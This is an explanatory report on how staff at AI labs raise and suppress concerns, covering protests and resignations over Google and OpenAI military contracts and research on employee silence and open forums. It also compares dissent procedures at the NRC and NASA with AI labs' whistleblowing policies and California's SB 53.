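Several employees left over the military contracts. In June a director at Google resigned, saying its management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Turner left the same month. In October two more DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned. Kirsch thought Google's oversight was too weak for military and classified work.

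Liguori had stopped working the day after Google confirmed the deal in April, using sick leave and holiday. In her resignation letter to colleagues, she urged them to "stay human" and argued that racing to deploy AI agents now would do more harm than good. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she joined in 2023 to work on electricity grids and began to doubt the company when she learned of its cloud contract with Israel. Her objection was mainly moral, and better test results would not have resolved it.

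She also told the BBC that her contract barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life. She said colleagues feared retaliation: "You feel you are being watched, you can't speak." Google replied that it had "dedicated channels for employees to safely raise any concerns" and strict policies against retaliation, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

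In the following weeks, dozens of DeepMind employees used an internal platform to discuss the clause banning criticism (Jornal 24 Horas, *Funcionários do Google querem ‘revelar a verdade sobre a IA’*, 2026). Some compared the ban to George Orwell's *1984* (Wilkins, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, 2026). Google said it did not enforce the clause against former employees and had changed its terms for new employees. Staff wanted the clause removed from existing contracts too, because they were still uncertain after an executive's assurance (International Business Times, *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses*, 2026).

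By 1 December the company was considering amending those contracts. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, credits Liguori's public campaign. The internal discussion may have helped, but it began after she spoke to the BBC. The people discussing the clause could also agree on a precise and inexpensive remedy, which people discussing a military contract rarely can.

### DeepMind's staff try to form a union

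In May, DeepMind's British staff asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. They wanted Google to restore the weapons pledge, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. One researcher hoped that a union would restore the leverage staff had lost since Maven. The CWU said that 98% of its members at DeepMind had backed the bid (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Only union members voted, and the CWU did not say how many there were, so the figure does not show how widely staff supported the bid. If 100 of the roughly 1,000 eligible staff were members, 98% of them would be less than a tenth of those eligible.

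Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). A CWU official said management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to both supporters and opponents of a union. On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, Bot Mutiny reported. Organisers expect a vote within months.

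Winning the ballot might not give staff a say over contracts. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind maintains that a union could bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, not over which projects employees work on. The organisers disagree. A recognised union would at least have the right to meet management, and managers could not leave its messages unanswered as easily as they left Turner's.

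### What is known of Anthropic's debate

Anthropic's leaders took the side that protesters at the other labs wanted their own companies to take, so the dispute tested Anthropic's open culture much less. Amodei wrote to staff within hours of the blacklisting, in the post that later leaked. Employees' replies have not become public. Arguing in Amodei's notebook that week that refusing was a mistake would have been awkward, and it is not known whether anyone made that argument internally.

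Anthropic's staff also had reason to ask harder questions about work the company was already doing. Claude had been running on the Pentagon's classified systems through a partnership with Palantir, a defence software company. Kahn reported that Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security work, said these versions of Claude had some of their usual safeguards reduced or removed. She was defending a rival deal, so her account needs checking. According to press reports, the military also used Claude in its operation against Iran. If employees debated any of this on Slack, the discussion has not become public.

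The only recent outside comment is gossip from a DeepMind employee, who told Steinhorn that people at Anthropic were "Dario-pilled", meaning unusually devoted to their chief executive. The employee also said that some were becoming interested in organising over how the company was governed.

### Why only OpenAI changed its terms

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff knew beforehand | A memo the evening before and an outline at an all-hands that afternoon | Press reports, and managers' assurances that Google would not accept | The company's public limits |
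| How leaders answered | Two all-hands and a memo on the changes | A memo that did not mention the contract | A post by Amodei after the blacklisting |
| What changed | Tighter limits on surveillance within three days | Nothing known in the contract | Anthropic kept its limits |

OpenAI's forums look better than Google's in this comparison, but public anger explains the company's decision to amend its contract at least as well as the forums do. Critics urged people to abandon ChatGPT, and over the same weekend Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store. Altman announced the changes on Monday, so Tuesday's all-hands cannot have prompted them. The Slack discussion could have, but it coincided with the boycott, and employees were making many of the same complaints as outsiders.

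Google received much less publicity in April. By then other companies had signed, and the researcher who spoke to Nolan suspected that Google hoped people had moved on. Google also depends less on any one product than OpenAI does on ChatGPT, whose users can switch to a competitor in minutes.

The number of protesters alone does not explain the difference. About 1,000 Google employees eventually signed the letter against its deal, ten times the number of OpenAI employees who signed the February letter. But Google already had more than 100,000 employees in 2019, so its signatories were less than 1% of the staff, compared with roughly 3% at OpenAI and 5% in the Maven campaign. A company may care more about the share of its staff who sign than about the total, and most about which employees they are.

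Government pressure probably affected both deals. By April, the administration had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing, and Google could have faced similar legal and business risks if it had refused too. The Pentagon also needed Google less than it had needed OpenAI. On 27 February, it was losing the only leading model cleared for its classified systems, and officials did not regard xAI's Grok as a full replacement, so OpenAI could ask for a good deal. Two months later, the Pentagon had agreements with both OpenAI and xAI. By 1 May, it had named eight companies in agreements for its classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

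OpenAI's critics also had the advantage of being able to read some of the contract. Lawyers and employees pointed out that the first version left room for the government to analyse Americans' data bought from brokers, and Altman's amendment dealt with that. Google published no terms, and it had already signed by the time a leak revealed some of them. Even at OpenAI, a specific complaint was not always enough. Critics had objected just as clearly to the wording on autonomous weapons, but the amendment did not change it.

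## What research finds about speaking up and about visible online discussion

Only a few per cent of staff signed the letters against military contracts at Google and OpenAI. Some of the rest supported the contracts or had no opinion, and others opposed them but kept quiet. Researchers have long studied such silence alongside employee voice, which means voluntarily raising a concern, idea or disagreement at work. More recently, some have studied what changes when colleagues can read one another's conversations online. Most of this research was done in banks, hospitals, factories and business schools.

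### Why employees keep quiet

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman compared two responses to an organisation in decline, leaving (exit) and trying to change it from within (voice). He used loyalty mainly to explain why some people put off leaving and argue instead, though *A spiral of voice?* (Madsen and Johansen, 2019) describes it as a third option. Managers may listen more closely to someone who could easily leave, but that person has less reason to stay and argue. If the people who care most about quality leave first, the organisation loses its best critics when it needs them.

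Dissatisfied employees can also stay and say nothing. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees who were taking part-time business degrees. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to tell a boss about something they considered important. Fifteen had kept quiet about a colleague's or boss's poor performance, 14 about problems in how the organisation worked, and eight about ethics or fairness.

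Twelve of the 40 interviewees feared a label such as "troublemaker", 11 feared damaging relationships they relied on, and 10 thought that speaking up would change nothing. Nine feared punishment, such as losing a promotion, and eight did not want to hurt someone else. A ban on retaliation mainly helps with the fear of punishment. An anonymous channel might also protect people from labels, but it would not help with the belief that speaking up is pointless. The sample is too small to rank these concerns reliably, and the interviewees were volunteers who knew the topic in advance.

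Twenty-six of the 34 said colleagues knew about the same problem and also felt unable to raise it. Some had learned to keep quiet by watching others. One woman at a financial firm knew her boss had told a colleague who complained, "you got what you deserved".

In *Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken summarise their 2000 theory of organizational silence, in which employees widely withhold concerns because they believe that speaking up is dangerous or useless. They trace this silence to senior managers who fear criticism and believe that employees are selfish, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers set up few channels for criticism and react badly to what they hear. Employees then discuss what they have seen, often with poor information. If someone criticises a plan and later misses a promotion, colleagues may conclude that the company punished her,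 even if it had another reason.

On an open forum, colleagues can see how a manager treats a critic instead of relying on gossip. This encourages them to speak up if the manager answers well. But moderators who delete a post can discourage thousands of people at once from speaking up, as Meta's may have done when they removed comments about a new director.

Morrison and two colleagues later found that a sense of powerlessness plays a key role in why employees stay silent. They ran a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*.

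Employees also follow unwritten rules that they may never have discussed with anyone. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, examined these rules in four studies, beginning with interviews at a large corporation. Madsen and Johansen list five beliefs that they found:

- Managers identify with the way things are, so they take suggestions as personal criticism.
- Employees need solid data or a solution before they speak.
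- It is disloyal to challenge or expose a boss in front of the boss's superiors.
- Managers dislike bad news or a challenge in front of a group unless someone has warned them privately.
- Speaking up can harm a career.

Ines, the engineer in the invented medicines chatbot example, broke several of these rules with one post. She had a suspicion and incomplete data, she offered no solution, and the launch manager learned of the problem at the same time as everyone else. An open forum is useful for pooling evidence because people can share incomplete concerns with everyone at once, but this also makes a post there feel rude.

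*Implicit Voice Theories* also found that people sometimes experience this reluctance as "a sense of inappropriateness" rather than sharp fear (quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*). A promise that nobody will suffer for posting does not address that feeling. Employees may need to see respected colleagues post half-formed doubts before they believe the channel is the right place for such doubts.

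### Safety within a team

Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, defined psychological safety as a shared belief among a team's members that the team is "safe for interpersonal risk taking". It differs from friendliness, since members of a close team may avoid disagreement to stay close.

Amy Edmondson surveyed 427 members of 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer and asked managers outside each team to rate it. Psych Safety's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, a summary of the study, reports that psychological safety accounted for 63% of the variation between teams in learning behaviour, such as asking for help and discussing errors, when members rated themselves, and 35% when the outside managers rated them. The lower figure is more trustworthy, because people who feel good about their team may give it high marks for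 everything.

The survey measured teams only once, so it could not establish whether teams learn more because they feel safe, or feel safe because past mistakes led to useful conversations. Randomised trials can separate these explanations. Psych Safety's list of later research includes a 2025 trial by Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe on how to foster psychological safety in teams.

When colleagues pointed out drips on a finished part, members of the factory's furniture-staining team used to look for a fault to hold against them in return. Later, they thanked them instead. They also showed parts to outsiders without saying what worried them, which gave them an unbiased second opinion. Ines could likewise ask a colleague to look over the test before she mentions the repeated questions.

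Psychological safety varied considerably between teams within this company. In an earlier hospital study, Edmondson had also found that nurses in one team routinely reported drug errors, while nurses in another described being put on trial for them. A company-wide forum mixes people from both kinds of team. An engineer whose own team welcomes corrections may post a doubt about the work of a team that treats corrections as attacks, and neither side will understand the other's reaction. A survey that gives the company one average score for openness would miss these differences between teams.

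### When many people know about a problem

People may keep quiet even when they feel safe and expect speaking up to make a difference. In *The voice bystander effect*, Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019) tested whether employees speak up less about a problem that their colleagues also know about. They took the idea from the bystander effect, people's tendency to help less when others who could help are present.

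The researchers first surveyed 132 employees and 25 managers at a Fortune 500 company. They then ran a laboratory experiment with 163 business undergraduates and an online experiment in which 440 American workers responded to an imagined situation, according to the Institute for Public Relations. In all three studies, people who thought that others knew about the problem felt less responsible for raising it and were less willing to do so. The effect was stronger when their colleagues got on well with the manager and so seemed better placed to speak. Maryland Smith, the university business school where two of the researchers worked, reports that the results held after the team accounted for how safe and how useful people thought speaking up would be.

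Common knowledge helps people act when many of them have to act, as in a protest. But only one person needs to warn the launch manager, so each person can leave it to someone else.

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann called the second situation the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose N employees know about a fault. If at least one reports it, they all receive a benefit worth 1. Each person who reports it loses 0.2 in time, awkwardness or risk. The employees decide at the same moment, without consulting one another.

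Each person would rather someone else spoke but can't be sure that anyone will. If they are all alike, the stable outcome is for each to stay silent with the same probability, q, which makes speaking and silence equally attractive. Speaking is worth 1 − 0.2, or 0.8, whatever the others do. Silence is worth 1 if any of the other N − 1 people speaks and 0 otherwise, so it is worth 1 − q^(N−1) on average. Setting the two equal gives q^(N−1) = 0.2. The chance that all N stay silent is q^N, which equals 0.2^(N/(N−1)).

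| People who know | Chance that a given person speaks | Chance that nobody speaks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 19.7% |

As the group grows, the chance that nobody speaks approaches 20% but never reaches it. A person who knew that nobody else would speak would always do so, because they would gain more than they would lose.

Each person's willingness to speak up falls sharply in a large group, but the risk that nobody speaks up rises much less, because a large group has more people who might do so. Hussain and colleagues' results concern individual willingness, so they do not establish that managers hear less often about problems known to many people.

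The calculation also assumes that everyone has equally strong reasons to stay silent, but real workforces include a few people who will speak regardless. If one employee in 100 is like that, a group of 10 has about a 10% chance of including at least one, while a group of 1,000 almost certainly does. Sophie Zhang was such a person at Facebook. The model also assumes that one report is enough to get the fault fixed, and her experience with Honduras suggests this is often too optimistic.

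An open forum changes the situation because employees can see whether anyone has spoken up. An employee who finds no post about a fault after two days can write one herself. But once a post exists, hundreds of readers may each assume that someone else has told the person in charge, so nobody does. Maryland Smith (2019) similarly warned that online rumour mills might hinder reform at companies with culture problems, even though they give employees a voice.

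In research covered by ScienceBlog's *The Power of Silence in Open Secrets Shapes Workplaces, Communities*, the philosopher Sam Berstler argues that an open secret can become harder to deal with the longer it goes unmentioned. A forum post can at least end the pretence that nobody knows.

### How a large audience supplies a missing fact

A larger audience is, however, more likely to supply evidence that few people have, such as the complaints about wrong doses that Ines had not heard of. If each reader has a 0.2% chance of holding a missing fact, the chance that all five members of a team lack it is 0.998^5, or about 99%, so the team supplies the fact about 1% of the time. A forum with 1,000 readers supplies it about 86% of the time. It takes around 350 readers to reach an even chance.

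This calculation generously assumes that everyone reads the post, understands why the fact matters and replies. If only one in four of the people who know the fact does all that, 1,000 readers supply it 39% of the time. The calculation also assumes that readers know different things. If the 1,000 readers belong to 100 teams of 10, and the members of each team all know the same things, the company has only 100 independent chances, and the figure is 18% even if everyone who knows the fact replies.

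The bystander effect should be weaker here than with an open secret. Among 1,000 readers, only two on average know the fact, and neither has much reason to think somebody else will share it. Even if exactly two people knew it and were aware of each other, the chance that both would stay silent in the volunteer's dilemma would be 4%, given the same burden of speaking up. A poster can encourage them by asking a specific question. "Has any clinic reported a wrong dose?" will probably bring better replies than "Does anyone else have concerns?", because the person who has spoken to the clinic can tell that the question is meant for her.

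The person with the missing fact may have heard it only secondhand, as Ines's colleague in customer support had. In *Not just hearsay and rumor*, Stubben, Burris and colleagues analysed more than two million reports made through internal reporting systems at publicly traded American companies and found that managers were more likely to believe and act on secondhand reports than firsthand ones. Those reports came through formal systems, so managers might not treat a passing remark on Slack the same way.

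Readers can also learn whom to ask next time. In *Ambient Awareness*, Leonardi (2013) compared two similar groups at a large financial company, only one of which could use a new enterprise social network. After six months, the group with access had become 31% better at identifying who knew what and 88% better at identifying who knew whom, while the other group had not improved. Social Media Today gives the second figure as 71%.

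These gains are relative, so someone who had correctly named the expert 40 times out of 100 would now do so about 52 times. Employees posted only about once a week on average, so most of the learning must have come from reading. Leonardi compared the marketing and operations departments without randomly assigning individuals to them, so something else that happened in marketing during those months could account for part of the gain.

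*Ambient Awareness* measured how well people knew their colleagues' expertise, but not whether they raised more doubts. Social Media Today reports that younger employees were warier of the network because their bosses might see what they wrote. Such employees can still learn from the forum but don't contribute much to it.

*Social Media, Knowledge Sharing, and Innovation*, a field study of a new network at a large financial company, distinguishes two ways readers learn: by reading messages, from which they can judge what a colleague knows, and by seeing who talks to whom. It also found that people can avoid duplicating work if they gather this information day by day, before they have a problem to solve. A channel that opens only for emergencies would not let them do that.

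### How staff criticised a Danish bank

Jyske Bank in Denmark, with about 4,000 employees in 110 locations, had a discussion forum called "The Word is Free" on the front page of its intranet. Everyone could start a discussion, comment or click "like" under their own name and picture. Madsen and Johansen interviewed 24 employees and collected four months of forum activity from 2014 and 2015, totaling 72 posts, 522 comments and 3,443 likes. The average post therefore received about 48 likes, from at most 1.2% of the staff.

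Forty-two of the posts grew into discussions involving people from all levels of the bank. The critical ones mostly concerned faulty technology, products and ways of working. Employees usually wrote politely, avoided blaming individuals and borrowed management's language. One adviser complained that the telephones "shouldn't be like this in Denmark's most customer-oriented bank", quoting the bank's slogan. A branch manager described trouble with a new credit card as a risk of bad publicity.

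Posts that turned a daily annoyance into a question about the bank's strategy or image won support from colleagues, and managers or support staff then felt they had to answer. Posts that did not do this, and the few angry outbursts, got no answer. Madsen and Johansen call the pattern a "spiral of voice". They adapted the phrase from the spiral of silence, a theory of public opinion in which people who believe they are in a minority keep quiet, which makes their view look even rarer and discourages others who share it from speaking.

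The first steps in such a spiral are hard. An interviewee said it was easier to be "number 368" than to speak first, and thought that even the first person to like a controversial post became a kind of co-signatory. Employees at Google DeepMind faced a similar choice when deciding whether to click a heart under a post about the Pentagon. A small group can start the spiral, since most employees at the bank did not react to most posts.

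Managers typically waited one to three days before replying, then thanked the employee and either promised a solution or explained at length why nothing would change. Employees often accepted the explanation. Some had turned to the forum because they had received no answer through the ordinary channels. "It forces the responsible person to respond," one said. Madsen (2020), in *Crossing hierarchies in organizations*, also describes staff at a Danish bank who deliberately used the visibility of online discussion in disputes with their superiors.

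Support staff disliked it, and one complained that trivial matters were "inflated out of proportion". They had a motive to complain because the posts exposed faults in their work, but the forum did reward good writing as well as important problems. An employee who described a serious fault clumsily could have lost out to a colleague who wrote a memorable line about the telephones. People who frame every harm as a threat to the company's image may also teach managers to think about the image first.

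The researchers chose Jyske Bank because it was known for openness and had run a forum since 2003. They suggest testing whether the pattern holds where speaking up is less safe. In *Participatory communication on internal social media*, Madsen (2018) compared a bank with ten other Danish organisations and found that different kinds of organisation developed different kinds of discussion, so installing the software is evidently not enough to produce a particular kind. Madsen, Gode and Andersen later studied a setting with higher stakes, a large Danish hospital in a crisis. In *Vertical and horizontal listening on internal social media*, they analysed 142 employee posts and how colleagues, support departments and managers listened to them.

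### Behind the curtain at a phone factory

Visibility can also make people hide what they know. Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, studied a Chinese mobile phone factory with 14,000 workers, where managers could see every production line across an open floor. Three students worked on the lines for a month without telling their colleagues they were researchers. The workers soon taught them quicker ways to do their tasks, and to stop using them whenever a manager came into view. Suggestion boxes on every line remained empty.

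Many of the tricks the workers hid helped the line meet its target, even though the company paid them a flat rate for each shift. But workers lacked the kind of data that managers wanted, so they had trouble justifying a new method to engineers. "We can't make a case for our findings," said a former operator who had become a training coordinator. Detert and Edmondson's interviewees similarly believed they needed solid data before speaking up.

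Bernstein then ran an experiment that one of the workers had suggested. He hung curtains around two randomly chosen production lines, each with a day and a night shift, and compared these four groups with 28 others for five months. Before the curtains went up, the four groups made an average of 216 defect-free devices an hour. Afterwards they made 240, a gain of about 11%, or 7 to 8% in calculations that allow for differences between individual lines. The comparison groups went from 219 to 218.

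People sometimes work harder because they know someone is studying them. Bernstein could largely rule this out for the night shift, whose output also rose even though its workers believed the curtains were there for the day shift. But he curtained only two physical lines, so something unusual about either one could have affected the result.

Workers behind the curtains could see others on their line better than before, since they no longer had to hide their methods. They learned neighbouring jobs and moved to help wherever work piled up. Managers could still follow each line's output electronically. The workers said they used the privacy to fix small problems, try out ideas before they had to explain them, and avoid interruptions.

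This suggests raising a safety doubt with a small audience first. Ines might show her first rough count to four colleagues who won't mind if it is wrong, then post it for everyone once it makes sense. She should not stop at the small group, because five people would supply a missing fact only about 1% of the time. If a company makes every draft visible, it may end up with fewer honest drafts. But it will miss evidence from outside a team if every discussion stays within that team.

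Bernstein's output figures only partly measure the risk of giving workers privacy. The shortcuts workers hid included cutting the fingertips off protective gloves and inspecting two phones at once. Workers insisted that their methods caused no quality or safety problems, and the count of defect-free devices supports the claim about quality. A shortcut in testing an AI model, however, might not cause a visible defect for more than a year.

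### How far the findings carry over to AI labs

Jyske Bank was closer in size to OpenAI or Anthropic than to Google, so its forum is a reasonable guide to how many people might react to a post at a lab, but a much weaker guide to what leaders will do about it. Any adviser could tell that the bank's telephones were bad, and nobody there gained from keeping them that way. Judging a doubt about a model's test takes a specialist, and acting on it may delay a launch while a competitor moves ahead, so a manager can answer within three days and thank the poster warmly but still release the model.

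The stakes in hospitals are closer to those in labs. But a nurse who reports a drug error knows that something has gone wrong, while a lab employee often only suspects that something might. The unwritten rule that people need solid data to speak up therefore constrains the lab employee more, because they may have to speak before anyone can collect the data.

Hirschman's argument about exit probably applies more strongly to labs than to the bank, because many AI researchers can easily find another job. When worried employees such as Alex Turner and Jacob Coxon leave, their former colleagues can still search their posts, but the person who would have pressed for an answer is gone.

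Bernstein's percentages should not be applied outside the factory. His workers did the same task 2,400 times a shift and he could count the results every hour, but nobody has an equivalent measure for safety research. The tendency to hide unfinished work from a boss seems much more general. It may even be stronger at a lab whose managers use AI to summarise everything their staff wrote that week, because the staff, unlike workers on an open factory floor, can't see when a manager is watching.

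Newer studies focus more closely on technology workplaces. Psych Safety's list includes two from 2026: a survey of research on psychological safety in software engineering teams, and a study of speaking up and staying silent at a technology company with a toxic culture.

Leaks and lawsuits also give people at a lab more to lose by speaking up. In the volunteer's dilemma, the chance that nobody in a large crowd speaks approaches the speaker's expected loss divided by the benefit. If fear of exposure raised that loss from one fifth of the benefit to one half, the chance of silence would rise from about 20% to about 50%, even though nobody had become less worried about the model.

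## Open forums compared with formal routes for raising technical risk

A formal route can improve those odds by taking reports anonymously, which makes speaking up less risky, and by obliging someone to reply, which makes it more worthwhile. AI labs have published little about how well their own routes work. The best evidence comes from two American agencies whose engineers have to judge the risk of rare but deadly failures, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and NASA.

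### The nuclear regulator's dissent procedures

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects its employees to discuss a disagreement informally first. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) compares two written procedures for disagreements that remain. An employee who helps write or review a draft can formally object to it by filing a non-concurrence. An employee who thinks the agency has already adopted a mistaken position can file a differing professional opinion. In 2018, a three-person panel reviewed each differing professional opinion, and the employee could appeal to the NRC's top staff official.

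A non-concurrence also slows the decision. The manager responsible for the document normally waits for an evaluation of the objection before signing, and can sign earlier only for a "compelling reason". A post on Slack or Memegen does not delay a decision in this way. Employees can file a differing professional opinion anonymously, but Harrison considered confidentiality impractical for a non-concurrence, presumably because colleagues handling a draft can see who objects to it.

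Few employees use either procedure. They filed 28 differing professional opinions in the decade from 2004, according to NRC (2014). Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) puts current filings under both procedures at about ten a year or fewer. That is roughly one a year for every 280 employees, based on the agency's 2020 staff of about 2,800. Mike King, who runs the NRC's operations, said the vast majority of its thousands of yearly decisions never need the procedures. Low use could also mean that employees are afraid to file. Harrison concluded that the number of filings cannot show whether the procedures work, because it can rise or fall for good or bad reasons.

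A study of reprisals in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) gives survey figures on how far staff trust the agency's formal procedures for raising disagreement. In 1994, only 25% of respondents thought the climate for filing a differing professional opinion was favourable, and some called filing one "suicidal to your career". By 2015, about 62% of employees said they would be willing to use the procedures, and about 15% said they would not. Of the unwilling, 82% cited fear of negative consequences, which is about one in eight of all employees.

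The NRC found it encouraging that only 15% were unwilling to file. But sometimes only one engineer has noticed a flaw. If she is typical, there is about a one in seven chance that she would be unwilling to file, and almost a one in four chance that she would be unsure.

People who had filed objections were much less positive. In a survey covered by Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014), three quarters reported poor performance reviews afterwards, and 63% felt excluded from work activities. Only 32% said that managers had fully considered their views before deciding. The group was small, and people with a bad experience may have been more likely to respond. The NRC's inspector general found several employees whose ratings fell in the period right after they filed a non-concurrence, but could not establish that filing caused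 the drop. The first recommendation in the inspector general's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* was that managers define what they expected of the procedure and tell the staff.

Managers and dissenters also want different things from the procedures. Harrison collected more than 400 concerns about them. Employees who had filed objections mostly doubted that the procedures were effective, while managers who had decided cases mostly thought they were inefficient. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2020) received responses from 2,132 employees. Non-supervisors, the people most likely to need the procedures, rated them significantly lower than the agency as a whole did.

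In March 2026, after Congress and the White House pressed it to work faster, the NRC addressed the managers' complaint. A non-concurrence used to take 59 business days, and the agency now aims for 11 to 15. Its target for a differing professional opinion fell from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. Two trial cases took an average of 7.5 days. Reviewers will now work only on one objection until they finish it, which should save time without making reviews less thorough. A new screening tool that ranks objections by their importance to safety is riskier, because people often learn how serious a problem is only by investigating it.

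### The foam strike on Columbia

NASA's managers misjudged how serious a problem was in this way in January 2003. The space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January, and a piece of insulating foam from its fuel tank struck it 81.9 seconds later. Engineers spotted the strike on film the next morning, according to Spaceflight Now's *Decision-making during the flight*. Debris had been hitting shuttles for two decades, and years of safe landings had made such strikes look tolerable. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that NASA had to replace more than 300 heat-protection tiles after Columbia's first flight in 1981, even though the design required the tank to shed no debris.

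The engineers assessing the damage wanted photographs of the shuttle in orbit, because they could not begin a meaningful analysis without a clear view of the damage. A later NASA presentation describes urgent requests made through several routes, all of which the shuttle programme's managers shut down. In effect, the engineers had to show that the damage was serious before they could get the photographs they needed as evidence.

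On 22 January Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, wrote an email calling the decision not to take photographs "bordering on irresponsible". He cited the safety posters around the site that read "If it's not safe, say so" and added, "Yes, it's that serious," according to spacetoday.net's *Email message shows shuttle engineer's concern* (2003). He addressed the email to more than a dozen officials but never sent it, and gave a printout to a supervisor instead. A NASA spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (2003) that Rocha had apparently held back because of the email's tone.

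Other engineers at NASA and Boeing exchanged emails about the foam, so quite a few people knew of the worry, but none of the emails obliged a manager to answer it. A Boeing analysis predicted a safe return. Columbia broke up on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The investigators asked in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) why managers had dismissed the strike "despite the concerns of their engineers". One of them, Sally Ride, who had also investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, noticed "echoes" of it.

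Nobody can know whether sending the email would have helped. One of the dozen officials might have stepped in, but programme managers had already refused requests from several people with the same worry. The engineers needed someone outside the shuttle programme who could order a photograph, rather than many more colleagues who shared their concern.

After the accident, NASA built up an engineering staff independent of its programmes, BTW Media reported. By 2018, according to Harrison, the agency also had an ombudsman and an anonymous way to submit differing views, and it separated authority over programmes from authority over technical questions. An engineer in Rocha's position could then appeal to someone not responsible for the programme's schedule. But independent engineers can still be wrong. On the first flight after the accident, in July 2005, Discovery's tank also shed a large piece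 of foam, and NASA paused flights again.

### Reporting routes at AI labs

In June 2024 a group of current and former AI employees asked for an independent route of their own. Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, called on AI companies to accept four principles:

- Companies would not ban or punish criticism about risks.
- They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
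- They would support "a culture of open criticism".
- They would not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other processes had failed.

Eleven of the 13 "Right to Warn" signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and six of the 13 withheld their names. They used "open criticism" to mean that staff could take their concerns to the public, the board or regulators, as long as they protected trade secrets, so active discussion on an internal Slack would not be enough. Saunders explained in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that people should be able to get a concern addressed without trusting the company to handle it properly by itself.

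That October OpenAI became the first leading lab to publish its reporting policy, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an assessment by the AI whistleblower support group AIWI. Under the current version, *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and normally to give an update within 30 days, but it sets no deadlines for safety concerns. It tells staff that safety concerns are "often best raised" in ordinary discussion, because judging them takes a lot of context, but that staff can also contact the compliance team or use an anonymous Integrity Line.

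The compliance team then consults experts. It may pass the concern to senior leaders or a board committee, or conclude that the right people are already dealing with it. OpenAI says this process is "not considered a formal investigation". The reviewers check whether the right people made the decision with enough information, rather than whether the decision was correct.

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists an emergency alert system, a general forum for sharing concerns and an anonymous channel for reporting possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks. In its answers for Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Anthropic said its whistleblowing policy was not public. It has since published a whistleblowing policy on breaches of those rules, which it updated in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Responsible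 Scaling Policy*. AIWI wrote in January that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had yet to publish their whistleblowing policies.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of this compulsory for the largest AI developers. They must offer an anonymous internal process and send a monthly update to anyone who uses it, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. They must also give their officers and directors a quarterly summary and notify employees of their rights every year, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). AIWI found no commitment to the monthly updates or quarterly summaries in OpenAI's policy, though the company may provide them anyway.

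These duties cover a narrow set of dangers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a "catastrophic risk" must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It must also involve weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that an AI system commits with no meaningful human oversight, or a loss of control over the system. The law would not cover Ines's medicines chatbot if it harmed patients one at a time, even if it harmed many.

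The law protects reports of such risks only from employees who work on managing critical safety incidents, though any employee can report a breach of the law itself. The law excludes contractors, whereas the NRC lets its own contractors file differing professional opinions. California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the law's threshold for a large developer, takes in that much about every ten minutes. An employee can also sue for damages, which could cost the company far more.

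### How the routes compare

The table sets an open forum beside a confidential report, as at OpenAI, and a dissent procedure like the NRC's.

| | Open forum | Confidential report | Dissent procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Potentially the whole company | A few people who need to know | Reviewers and decision-makers, and sometimes the public |
| Anonymity | Rare | Usually available | At the NRC, only for challenges to adopted positions |
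| Duty to reply | None, though an audience adds pressure | Monthly updates for risks that SB 53 covers | A decision with reasons |
| Power to stop a decision | None | None, but reviewers can alert someone who has it | Normally delays the signing of a draft |
| Record | Searchable, but moderators can delete it | A case file that colleagues cannot read | A case file, which the agency may publish |
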